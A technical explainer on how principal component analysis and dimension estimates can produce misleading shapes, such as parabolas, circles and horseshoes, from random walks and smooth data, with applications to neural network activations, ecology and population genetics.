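# Spurious structure from principal component analysis and intrinsic-dimension estimates on neural network activations

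## Activations, principal components and intrinsic dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) and intrinsic-dimension estimation are two standard ways of summarising data that have too many coordinates to inspect directly. PCA produces a picture, usually a scatter of points or a curve on two axes, while dimension estimation gives roughly the number of independent directions the data use. Researchers who study neural networks rely on both methods because the networks produce vectors with thousands of entries. Some of the resulting shapes and numbers would appear whatever the network was computing, and recognising these cases requires a fairly exact understanding of what the two methods calculate.

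### From text to a data matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the network computes for one token at one layer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each activation has 4,096 entries.

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the total after layer ℓ as

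h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's initial vector. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) The activation at layer 20 is thus a sum of 41 terms, and the activation at layer 21 is the same sum with two more. Unless the new terms are large, neighbouring layers will look alike. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded Llama's residual stream at 64 points, before the attention and before the MLP of each of its 32 layers. They compared each coordinate's values at one point with its values at the next, across many text samples, and found correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

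To analyse activations, a researcher stacks them into a matrix with one row per observation and one column per coordinate. The researcher chooses what counts as an observation. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of each of 483 sentences, which gives 483 rows per language. Fernando and Guitchounts used one row for each recording point for each text sample, so a thousand samples would give 64,000 rows. The rows can also be successive tokens of one passage or successive moments in training, though rows taken during training often hold the network's parameters instead of its activations. When the rows have a natural order like this, the sequence is called a trajectory.

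### Principal component analysis

The calculation starts by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that the data are centred on the origin. The centred matrix X has n rows, one per observation. For any unit vector a, Xa lists each observation's position along a, and the variance of these positions is aᵀSa, where S = XᵀX/(n − 1) is the covariance matrix.

The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. Maximising aᵀSa while holding the length of a at one leads to the equation

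Sa = λa

which means that a is an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning. The stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance along a. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on down. The last step is to project, that is, to replace each observation's thousands of coordinates with its positions along the first two or three components. Statisticians call those positions scores.

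A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A course chapter from SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, simulates the heights of 1,000 pairs of twins with a correlation of 0.95. The two eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so PC1 (in effect the pair's average height) explains 97.5% of the variance, and dropping the second component loses little information.

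Shuffling the rows does not change the principal components. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Signals to Trajectories* that order comes back only at the end, when someone connects the projected points in sequence. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so an arch and the same arch upside down are the same result.

### The same picture from a table of inner products

The n-by-n matrix G = XXᵀ compares the rows of X, rather than the columns as the covariance matrix does. Its entry for observations i and j is their inner product, which is large when the two lie in the same direction from the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

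Suppose u is an eigenvector of G with unit length, so that Gu = μu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀu) = μ(Xᵀu)

so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalue μ/(n − 1). Rescale it to unit length, project the data on it, and the scores come out as √μ · u. The eigenvectors of G therefore already are the plot, up to a stretch of each axis.

Horiike and Fujishiro (2025), in *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes*, derive PCA by looking for the projection that best preserves inner products. The squared distances between points determine the centred inner products, so the projected points can also be computed from a table of distances. The tutorial *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020) proves that classical multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from a table of distances, is the same as PCA when the distances are straight-line distances.

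The curve in a PCA plot depends only on how similar each pair of observations is, so two networks doing unrelated things will give identical plots if their tables of pairwise similarities match. If similarity falls off in some regular way as observations get further apart in the ordering, that pattern determines the shape of the curve, regardless of what the network computed.

### Four points, worked through

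Take a trajectory of four points in three dimensions: A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (1, 1, 0) and D = (1, 1, 1). Each step has length one and runs along an axis that no earlier step used. The mean is (0.75, 0.5, 0.25). After centring, the inner products are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| C | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
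| D | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The nonzero eigenvalues of this table are 1.707, 0.5 and 0.293, which add up to 2.5. PC1 therefore explains 68% of the variance, PC2 20% and PC3 12%. On the first two components the points land at

A (−0.85, −0.35), B (−0.35, 0.35), C (0.35, 0.35), D (0.85, −0.35)

and joining them in order draws a symmetrical arch. The covariance route gives the same scores, with PC1 pointing along (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) and PC2 along (0.71, 0, −0.71).

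PC2 is the first coordinate minus the third, up to scaling, so it rises at the first step and falls at the last, even though none of the three coordinates ever decreases. The arch is a correct projection of the data, but it would be a mistake to read its downward half as a return, because no step undoes any part of another.

Three equal steps along any three perpendicular directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would give the same table, and therefore the same arch.

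### Where trajectory plots came from

Researchers have long joined up projected points when studying neural networks. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman. In 1991, he applied PCA to a small recurrent network, which carries a state forward from word to word, and followed that state through a sentence.

The larger influence came from neuroscience. Once experimenters could record many neurons at a time, they could treat the activity at each instant as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and track how it moved. Hadid and colleagues describe how studies of movement and decision-making in monkeys shifted the field's attention from what individual neurons respond to towards how the state of a whole population changes. It helped that few axes were needed. Even in very high-dimensional recordings, they write, five to seven components often account for 80–90% of the variance.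 The approach also offered explanations of behaviour. In the motor system, for instance, activity before a movement appears to bring the population to a suitable starting state. In some cases that state is an attractor, meaning that activity returns to it after a disturbance.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks compute internally, had met a similar difficulty with single units, because one artificial neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Fernando and Guitchounts go further and compare the search for small circuits inside language models to the "grandmother cell", an early idea in neuroscience of a neuron that fires for one particular person. They propose treating the residual stream as a dynamical system, with layers as time steps.

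The substitution seems a reasonable way to look at the data, but it carries over an interpretive problem from the method. Hadid and colleagues warn that smooth signals, or similar signals shifted in time, can produce apparent rotations in a PCA plot even when the original signals contain no such oscillation. A residual stream that changes gradually from layer to layer could produce the same artifact.

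### Three ways to count dimensions

A wire bent into a spring lies in three-dimensional space, so describing the position of a point on it in that space takes three coordinates. The wire also occupies three linear dimensions, because no flat sheet contains all of it. But its intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

The number of coordinates is the least informative of these counts because it depends on how someone recorded the data. SOCR writes a helix in ten coordinates by adding seven columns of slight noise, but the underlying curve is still one-dimensional.

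For linear dimensions the obvious count is the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Rank is brittle, because the faintest noise in a new direction raises it by one. Researchers therefore often prefer the participation ratio,

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

which Chun and colleagues describe as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue hardly moves it. For the four points above it is 2.5²/3.25, or about 1.9, although their rank is 3. For SOCR's helix, which makes three turns of radius 1 while rising by π, it works out at about 2.7.

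Intrinsic dimension is a local property, usually estimated from distances between nearby points. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it if the points lie on a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet. The estimators researchers apply to activations are refinements of this idea.

A claim that activations are "low-dimensional" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure of dimension. The spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2.7, and both figures are correct. A longer, more tangled wire could wind through hundreds of linear dimensions and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1. A few directions with very large variance can also make the participation ratio low, even when activations vary more weakly along many others.

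### What "spurious" means

Structure is spurious when the same shape or number would also appear if the structure it is taken to show were absent. The eigenvectors and explained variance are computed correctly, but the inference from them to a claim about the network is unsound. The same result can therefore be spurious as evidence for one claim and good evidence for another. The arch above does show that A and D are far apart. It neither supports nor rules out the idea that the system reversed course, because an arch can appear with or without a reversal.

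Economists have used "spurious" in much this sense. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) studied economic series that wander over time instead of staying near a fixed level. They found that standard tests can wrongly indicate that a few common factors drive most of the wandering. They recommend repeating the analysis on the changes from one period to the next and comparing the results.

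*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) makes this point for neuroscience with three datasets that share the same principal components: an elliptical cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA fully describes the elliptical cloud, but it gives two dimensions for the dinosaur, which is a single continuous line. Dyer and Kording write that any result of dimensionality reduction is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". This is true of a plot taken alone, but further measurements can rule out many of those possibilities.

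Ordering, which can produce a shape, is one of the two sources of spurious structure that matter most for work on activations and training runs. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions with independent steps has most of its variance in the first few principal components and forms smooth, regular curves when projected onto them. Such a walk has no goal or plan, so a smooth curve is not by itself evidence of either.

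Sampling can also produce a misleading estimate. SOCR drew 500 points from each of three shapes in ten coordinates and estimated their intrinsic dimensions from the distances between points. The flat sheet came out at 1.98 and the helix at 1.12, both close to the truth. A cube filling all ten dimensions came out at only 6.92, because 500 points are too sparse to fill that many dimensions.

The participation ratio has a sampling problem of its own. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the value computed from P inputs and Q recorded neurons follows

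1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

A researcher can record every coordinate of a language model's activations, so the main concern is the number of inputs. If we count only the error from using a limited number of inputs, a true dimension of 50 would be estimated at about 33 from 100 inputs and about 48 from 1,000. Two datasets of different sizes could therefore appear to differ in dimension when they don't.

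Chun and colleagues derived a corrected estimator and tested it on a Llama 3 model, using sentences in nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was well below the corrected one. Like the corrected ratio, it rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it did not show some of the finer differences between layers.

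## Why a random walk becomes a smooth curve

The arch in the four-point example came from steps of equal length at right angles to one another. The steps of a random walk can point in any direction, but in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly equal in length and nearly at right angles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used this to work out what PCA does to a long random walk. With small changes, their calculation also covers walks with drift, momentum, shrinking steps or a pull toward a centre.

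### From random steps to a fixed table

Let x_t be the position after t steps, so that

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t = ξ_1 + ξ_2 + … + ξ_t

where each step ξ is an independent random vector with mean zero. Choose the unit of length so that the average squared length of a step is 1. In d dimensions, with the variance spread evenly over the coordinates, the inner product of two different steps averages zero and typically misses zero by about 1/√d. For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, which puts the steps within about half a degree of perpendicular. The inner product adds up thousands of small positive and negative terms, and these nearly cancel. A step's squared length adds up thousands of squares, which cannot cancel, so it stays close to 1.

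Now stack the n steps as the rows of a matrix R. The table of their inner products, RRᵀ, is approximately the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The positions are X = LR, where L has ones on and below the diagonal, because row t adds up the first t steps. Centring multiplies X by another fixed matrix, C, which subtracts each column's mean. The centred inner-product table is therefore

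G = C L R Rᵀ Lᵀ C ≈ C L Lᵀ C

and R has dropped out. What remains depends only on the number of steps. Bell-shaped noise and coin flips give the same table, provided the variance is finite and spread over many directions. The distances show this more simply. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between points i and j is |i − j|, the number of steps between them.

### The eigenvectors are cosines

Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, found a short, exact way to get the eigenvectors of this table. They worked with its pseudo-inverse, the matrix that undoes G on every vector with mean zero. Since G comes from adding steps up, undoing it means taking differences. If D is the matrix that turns a list into its successive differences, then applying D to the centred positions returns the steps, and it follows that the pseudo-inverse of G is DᵀD. For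 four points that is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

This matrix is the Laplacian of a path graph, a row of points each joined to its neighbours. Applied to a list of numbers u, it gives 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} at each interior point. At each end, it gives the value there minus the value at the only neighbour.

Try the wave u_t = cos(θ(t − ½)). Since cos(a − θ) + cos(a + θ) = 2 cos a cos θ, the interior rows return the same wave multiplied by 2 − 2cos θ. The end rows agree with this if an imaginary extra point beyond each end has the same value as the end point. At the start that is automatic, because a cosine is symmetric about zero. At the far end it requires θ = πk/n for a whole number k. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G are therefore

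u_k(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), λ_k = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1

Over the whole walk, PC1 traces half a period of a cosine, PC2 a full period and PC3 one and a half. People who simulate molecules already treat this pattern as a warning sign. The *Covariance analysis* page in the manual for GROMACS, a molecular simulation package, recommends checking the "cosine content" of components because random diffusion produces these waves.

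For n = 4, the three cosines of πk/n are 0.707, 0 and −0.707, so the denominators are 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The eigenvalues are then 1.707, 0.5 and 0.293, the same as those of the four-point arch.

The eigenvalues add up to (n² − 1)/6, which is 2.5 for four points. In a long walk, 2 − 2cos(πk/n) is close to π²k²/n² for the leading components, so λ_k is about n²/(π²k²). Dividing by n²/6 gives the explained variance of component k:

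6/(π²k²)

| Points in the walk | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| 32 | 60.9% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| Very many | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% |

The variance shares of the components have nearly reached their limits by 32 points. Twelve components are enough to explain 95% of the variance, however long the walk is. The participation ratio approaches (π²/6)²/(π⁴/90) = 2.5 as the walk gets longer. A walk that moves in a new direction at every step therefore appears two- or three-dimensional by this measure.

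Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the prediction on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. On the first five components, the predicted and observed waves mostly differed by less than the width of the lines in their plot.

### The parabola and its turning point

Write θ for π(t − ½)/n, which runs from almost 0 to almost π during the walk. PC1 is proportional to cos θ and PC2 to cos 2θ. Because

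cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1

PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. For a walk of 1,000 steps, PC1 runs from about −14 to 14 step lengths and PC2 from about −7 to 7. PC3 is a cubic function of PC1, so plotting those two gives an S-shaped curve. Any two components plotted against each other form a Lissajous curve, the figure made by two cosines of different frequency.

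PC2 turns where θ = π/2, halfway through the walk, even though the steps just before and after the midpoint are independent draws from the same distribution. If a researcher discarded the second half of the data and ran PCA again, the turn would move to the middle of the remaining data, a quarter of the way through the original walk. Someone could easily misread PC1 as steady progress and PC2 as a process that builds up and then reverses. In *The purposeful drunkard* (2025), interpretability researcher Vaintrob describes encountering this interpretation in plots of network layers.

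### Fossils, influenza and some disputed errors

The parabola was known before anyone connected it with neural networks. Moore and Ahmed credit it to Bookstein's *Random walk as a null model for high-dimensional morphometrics of fossil series* (2012), which is about how organisms' shapes change through the fossil record. Bookstein warned that principal components distort such data in ways that tend to mislead, and proposed tests for distinguishing stasis or a directional trend from a random walk.

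Moore and Ahmed came to the problem through work on influenza. Biologists map strains of the H3N2 virus so that two strains are farther apart when antibodies against one work less well on the other, and two dimensions had seemed to be enough. To see what this result meant, Moore and Ahmed simulated a virus wandering at random in 100 dimensions, fitted maps to 90% of the simulated distances and used the maps to predict the rest. Maps with more than two dimensions predicted no better than two-dimensional maps. In the real data, the squared distance between yearly averages grew almost in proportion to the number of years between them, which a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions would be unlikely to produce.

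In an extreme case they found, a mapping method that preserves only the rank order of distances can lay a whole high-dimensional walk along a straight line with no error, because the distance between two points in the walk depends only on how many steps separate them.

PCA is misleading here because the axes are computed from the same points that are plotted on them. When Moore and Ahmed computed the components from the first half of a walk and projected the second half onto them, PC1 lost most of its advantage.

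Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed this approach and wrote that they had corrected "several errors" in it, including the sum of the eigenvalues. However, the 2017 preprint's sum, (n² − 1)/6, is correct. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum before centring. Using that sum directly would give PC1 a share of only 20%, but they reach the correct law by requiring the shares to add up to one. The preprint's formula for walks of finite length is too small by a factor of three, though its limit for long walks is correct.

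Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's proof is also less rigorous than the exact one. They approximate the matrix of differences by a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry moved to the front. A circulant matrix describes a walk that ends where it began. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper complained of "an extremely precarious level of rigor" and named this substitution as an example. The complaint seems fair, because a closed walk cannot have half a cosine wave as its first component. The result still holds, because the path Laplacian gives the same cosines without the approximation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's lasting additions are the Lissajous curves and most of the variants below.

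### How many dimensions it takes

The derivation replaced RRᵀ with the identity matrix, which strictly requires many more dimensions than steps. Vaintrob's plots suggest that the smooth curve appears with far fewer dimensions. A 5-dimensional walk still looks random on its top two components, but 250 points in 25 dimensions already look suspiciously orderly, and in 100 dimensions the path moves steadily from one side to the other.

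A commenter on the post argued that the effect depends very little on the ratio of dimensions to steps, and that PC1 tends to hold at least 6/π² of the variance, about 61%, regardless. This is true on average, because the average of the table G over many walks is the same in any number of dimensions, and the average largest eigenvalue of G can't be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of the average G. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, the mean share of PC1 stayed close to 61% whatever the length or dimension of the walk. Individual walks varied more when there were fewer dimensions, and some fell below 61%.

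But a large share on PC1 doesn't make a curve smooth. A one-dimensional walk has all its variance on PC1 and looks as jagged as ever. For the shape, the best evidence comes from Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*. They proved that smooth waves emerge as the numbers of dimensions and steps both grow, at whatever relative rates. They then simulated series with a weak pull toward a mean and measured how far each component fell short of a perfect match (a score of 1) with its predicted wave. With 1,000 time steps, the typical shortfalls were:

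| Dimensions | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Cutting the walk from 1,000 steps to 50 made little difference, so 100 dimensions give a recognisable parabola even when there are ten times as many steps as dimensions. Each coordinate follows its own one-dimensional random walk, and G is the sum of one table per coordinate. Adding up 100 tables is enough to bring out the slow waves, but more are needed for the faint, fast ones.

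How smooth the curve looks depends on how many directions the steps use. Onatski and Wang's proof requires the effective rank of the steps to grow. This is their total variance divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. If a walk has 4,096 coordinates but its steps lie mostly along three directions, it will behave like a three-dimensional walk and look ragged. Moderately uneven variance across directions has little effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein took 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, using a random, lopsided covariance matrix, and still got recognisable Lissajous curves.

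### Drift, momentum and shrinking steps

Suppose every step also includes the same small push in a fixed direction, with length v measured relative to a typical random step. Over n steps, the push adds a straight ramp to the trajectory that contributes v²n/2 times as much variance as the random part. If the push is a tenth as long as a typical random step, the ramp contributes as much variance as the random part after 200 steps and five times as much after 1,000. By then, PC1 points almost exactly in the direction of the push and accounts for about 93% of the variance.

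The later components hardly change. PC2's wave is symmetric about the midpoint and the ramp is antisymmetric, so the drift cannot alter the wave, and the curve still turns halfway. PC1 now advances at a steady rate while PC2 levels off near the start and finish, so the ends of the parabola flare outwards. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this flare in the parameters of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, during training.

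Momentum makes each step carry over a fraction γ of the previous one, as many training algorithms do. Their formula for the eigenvalues can be rearranged as

λ_k = 1/[(2 − 2cos θ_k)(1 + γ² − 2γ cos θ_k)], with θ_k = πk/n

The first bracket is the plain random walk. The second is nearly constant for slow waves and larger for fast ones, so momentum suppresses the fast waves and shifts variance toward the leading components. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives PC1 about 76% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 5%. If the walk is long enough at the same γ, the shares return to 61%, 15% and 7%.

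When the steps shrink over time, the squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them, rather than the number of steps. The waves are then only roughly cosines, and their turning points fall at about equal intervals of distance travelled. If the step length decays exponentially to a tenth of its starting value, the walk covers half its total distance early on, and PC2 turns about 26% of the way through the steps. So a turn well away from the midpoint doesn't prove that an event occurred either.

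To study this case, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression in 10,000 dimensions, measured how quickly its updates shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The PCA plots of the two trajectories looked very similar.

### A pull toward a centre

A random walk with a pull toward a centre is called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. At each step the position shrinks by a fraction α before the random step is added:

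x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

When α = 0 the process is a plain random walk, and when α = 1 each point is independent of the previous one. It is a common simplified model of late training, when noise randomly moves the parameters around a minimum of the error.

In one dimension the process keeps crossing the centre. In thousands of dimensions it never comes back. The random step is almost perpendicular to the current position, so the average squared distance from the centre, m, obeys

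m_t = (1 − α)² m_{t−1} + 1

which settles at 1/(α(2 − α)). Its square root is the critical distance,

r_c = 1/√(α(2 − α))

A plain walk takes about r_c² steps to get that far. So a process that starts at the centre behaves like a free random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps and afterwards wanders over a sphere of radius r_c. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted 1,000 steps at four strengths of pull:

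| α | r_c, in step lengths | Steps to reach it | PCA plots of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 71 | 5,000 | Almost identical to a free walk |
| 0.001 | 22 | 500 | Visibly starting to differ |
| 0.01 | 7 | 50 | Larger differences |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 5 | Unrecognisable |

The eigenvalues explain the loss of shape. For a weak pull they are roughly

λ_k ≈ 1/(α² + (1 − α)π²k²/n²)

(Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print 2πk/n where this formula has πk/n, but only πk/n agrees with the plain walk when α = 0.) Once α is much larger than πk/n, the first term dominates and component k has about the same variance as its neighbours. PCA then no longer reliably ranks slow waves above fast ones, and the plot becomes a cloud.

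A modest pull leaves most of the artifact in place. In Onatski and Wang's analysis, when αn varies evenly from 0 to 10 across the coordinates, PC1 still explains 38% of the variance and the first three components are still recognisable waves. They recount how the economist Harald Uhlig generated unrelated series that were about as persistent as 245 real economic indicators. The explained-variance curves for the generated and real data matched so closely that he at first suspected a bug in his code.

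The effect can also appear when only some of the coordinates are nonstationary. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates such a mix with 100 series over 100 time points. The first three components appear to explain 38% of the total variance, even though the series are unrelated.

In a real network the pull presumably differs from one direction to another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the directions with the weakest pull come to dominate the plot, because the trajectory keeps spreading along them after it has stopped spreading along the others. Even a relatively small number of such directions can make the whole trajectory look like a free random walk.

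## Why smooth or shifted signals produce waves

Like random walks, data that change gradually along an ordering usually have waves as principal components, and so do data in which many channels carry the same signal at slightly different times. Maxwell Shinn described both causes for neuroscientists in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). He called the waves phantom oscillations because the components oscillate even when the data do not.

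### Similarity that depends only on separation

Neighbouring frames are about equally similar throughout a film. Suppose the observations in a dataset have an exact version of this property at every separation, so that the inner product of two observations s places apart is always c(s). The matrix of inner products is then constant along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix.

Multiply this table by a wave, cos(ωt). Each observation t has one neighbour s places ahead and another s places behind, and their contributions combine neatly, because

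cos(ω(t + s)) + cos(ω(t − s)) = 2 cos(ωs) cos(ωt)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant:

λ(ω) = c(0) + 2c(1)cos(ω) + 2c(2)cos(2ω) + …

So the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ(ω). The same steps work for sin(ωt) and give the same eigenvalue. The argument fails only near the two ends of the ordering, where some neighbours are missing, so the eigenvectors on a long line are approximately waves.

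A random walk belongs to this family because the squared distance between two of its points depends only on the number of steps between them.

### Six sites around a lake

The result is exact on a ring, because a ring has no ends. For example, an ecologist might survey six sites around a lake and find six species, A to F. Site 1 has A, B and C, site 2 has B, C and D, and so on round to site 6, which has F, A and B. Each species occupies a single stretch of shore, so nothing in the data oscillates.

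Record presence as 1 and absence as 0. The inner product of two sites is then the number of species they share: 3 for a site with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for sites two apart and 0 for opposite sites. Centring subtracts 1.5 from every entry:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
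| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, so the matrix is circulant. One full cosine around the lake is (1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½). Multiplying the first row by it gives 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4, which is four times the cosine's first entry. The same holds for the other rows and entries, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The sine, which is proportional to (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1), also has eigenvalue 4. The only other nonzero eigenvalue is 1, for the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. PC1 and PC2 therefore explain 44% of the variance each, and PC3 explains 11%.

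The sine and cosine must have the same eigenvalue. If the ecologist started numbering from the next site along, the table would not change, so the cosine shifted by one site must also be an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. This shifted cosine is a mixture of the original cosine and the sine, so the sine must have eigenvalue 4 too. The alternating pattern has no partner because shifting it by one site only flips its sign. Because the sine and cosine axes have equal eigenvalues, the six sites plotted on them form the corners of a regular hexagon, which approaches a circle as the number of sites grows. Its orientation is arbitrary because every pair of perpendicular axes in that plane captures the same variance.

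The sites do form a ring, and the circle here is good evidence of that. It does not show that some quantity rises and falls around the lake, or that anything is rotating.

### The horseshoe

Now put the six sites in a row up a mountainside, with eight species. Site 1 has species A to C, site 2 has B to D, and site 6 has F to H. The inner products are still 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the two end sites no longer adjoin each other. The eigenvalues come out at 5.45, 3, 1, 0.55 and 0.33, so there is no tie, and PC1 and PC2 explain 53% and 29% of the variance. The sites land at

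| Site | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 5 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.11 | 0.87 |

They form a U when joined in order. Ecologists call this the horseshoe effect, and it has long made it harder to recover environmental gradients from species counts. Site 1 shares no species with site 4 or site 6, so both look equally different from it in the table, although site 6 is much farther up the mountain. When the slope is many times longer than the range of any one species, the ends of the horseshoe can bend back towards each other. Altitude alone produced both components in this example, but an ecologist might mistake PC2 for a second influence, such as soil or rainfall, that separates the middle of the slope from both ends.

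### Maps of human genes

Geneticists argued for years about the same pattern in two dimensions. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues computed principal components of gene frequencies in human populations and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the gradients and waves in these maps as traces of particular ancient migrations.

*Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) obtained much the same patterns without any such migrations. It simulated a square habitat of 31 by 31 populations, with the same steady rate of migration everywhere, and sampled 225 of them. Genetic similarity fell with distance, which was enough to produce the patterns. PC1 was a gradient across the habitat, and PC2 was a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was usually saddle-shaped, and PC4 was a mound or a bowl. These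 are the lowest-frequency two-dimensional cosine waves. JPEG image compression uses the same family of waves, and much of its efficiency comes from how close they are to the principal components of images.

Novembre and Stephens ran the two-dimensional simulation ten times, and the direction of the PC1 gradient varied from run to run. But about 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs had roughly matching maps for both PC1 and PC2, although their histories were independent. Two species can therefore have similar maps without having moved together. In a second simulation, they sampled 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations. By a standard test, 12 of the 49 possible components were statistically significant. The samples did have structure, but all 12 components arose only because neighbours are genetically similar.

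Novembre and Stephens also analysed a real case that resembles both the ring and the mountainside. Greenish warblers live in a ring of populations around the Tibetan plateau. The two ends of the ring meet in Siberia, but the birds there do not interbreed, so genetically the ring is an open chain. Using 62 genetic markers, they found a horseshoe rather than a circle. PC1 followed a bird's position along the chain, and PC2 followed its distance from the middle. The later components were too noisy to show waves, as in simulations with small samples.

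This does not rule out the ancient migrations, since similarity that decays with distance is compatible with many histories. But inferring a history from the map is difficult even when an expansion did happen. A 2012 review, *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, describes work by François and colleagues, who simulated farmers spreading across Europe and mixing with hunter-gatherers. The resulting gradients often ran at right angles to the direction of the spread.

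One response is to build the expected decay into the model. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines a probabilistic version of PCA with kriging, a standard method for interpolating spatial data, aiming to correct for the effect of distance when describing population structure.

### How much smoothing it takes

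The formula for λ(ω) also gives the variance each wave explains. λ(ω) is the Fourier transform of the similarity c(s), so it measures how strongly each frequency is present in the data. Smooth data contain mostly low frequencies, so PCA ranks the slowest waves first. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derived the corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid.

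The smoothness can come from the analysis itself. Neurons emit brief spikes, and experimenters usually blur these into a continuous firing rate before running PCA. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, used a bell-shaped filter with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. Their recordings contained real signals, but consider what such a filter does to pure noise in thousands of independent channels. For a one-second recording, treated as a loop to keep the arithmetic exact, the shares of variance are:

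| Filter width | PC1 and PC2 together | PC3 and PC4 together |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 19% | 18% |
| 50 ms | 39% | 29% |
| 100 ms | 74% | 23% |

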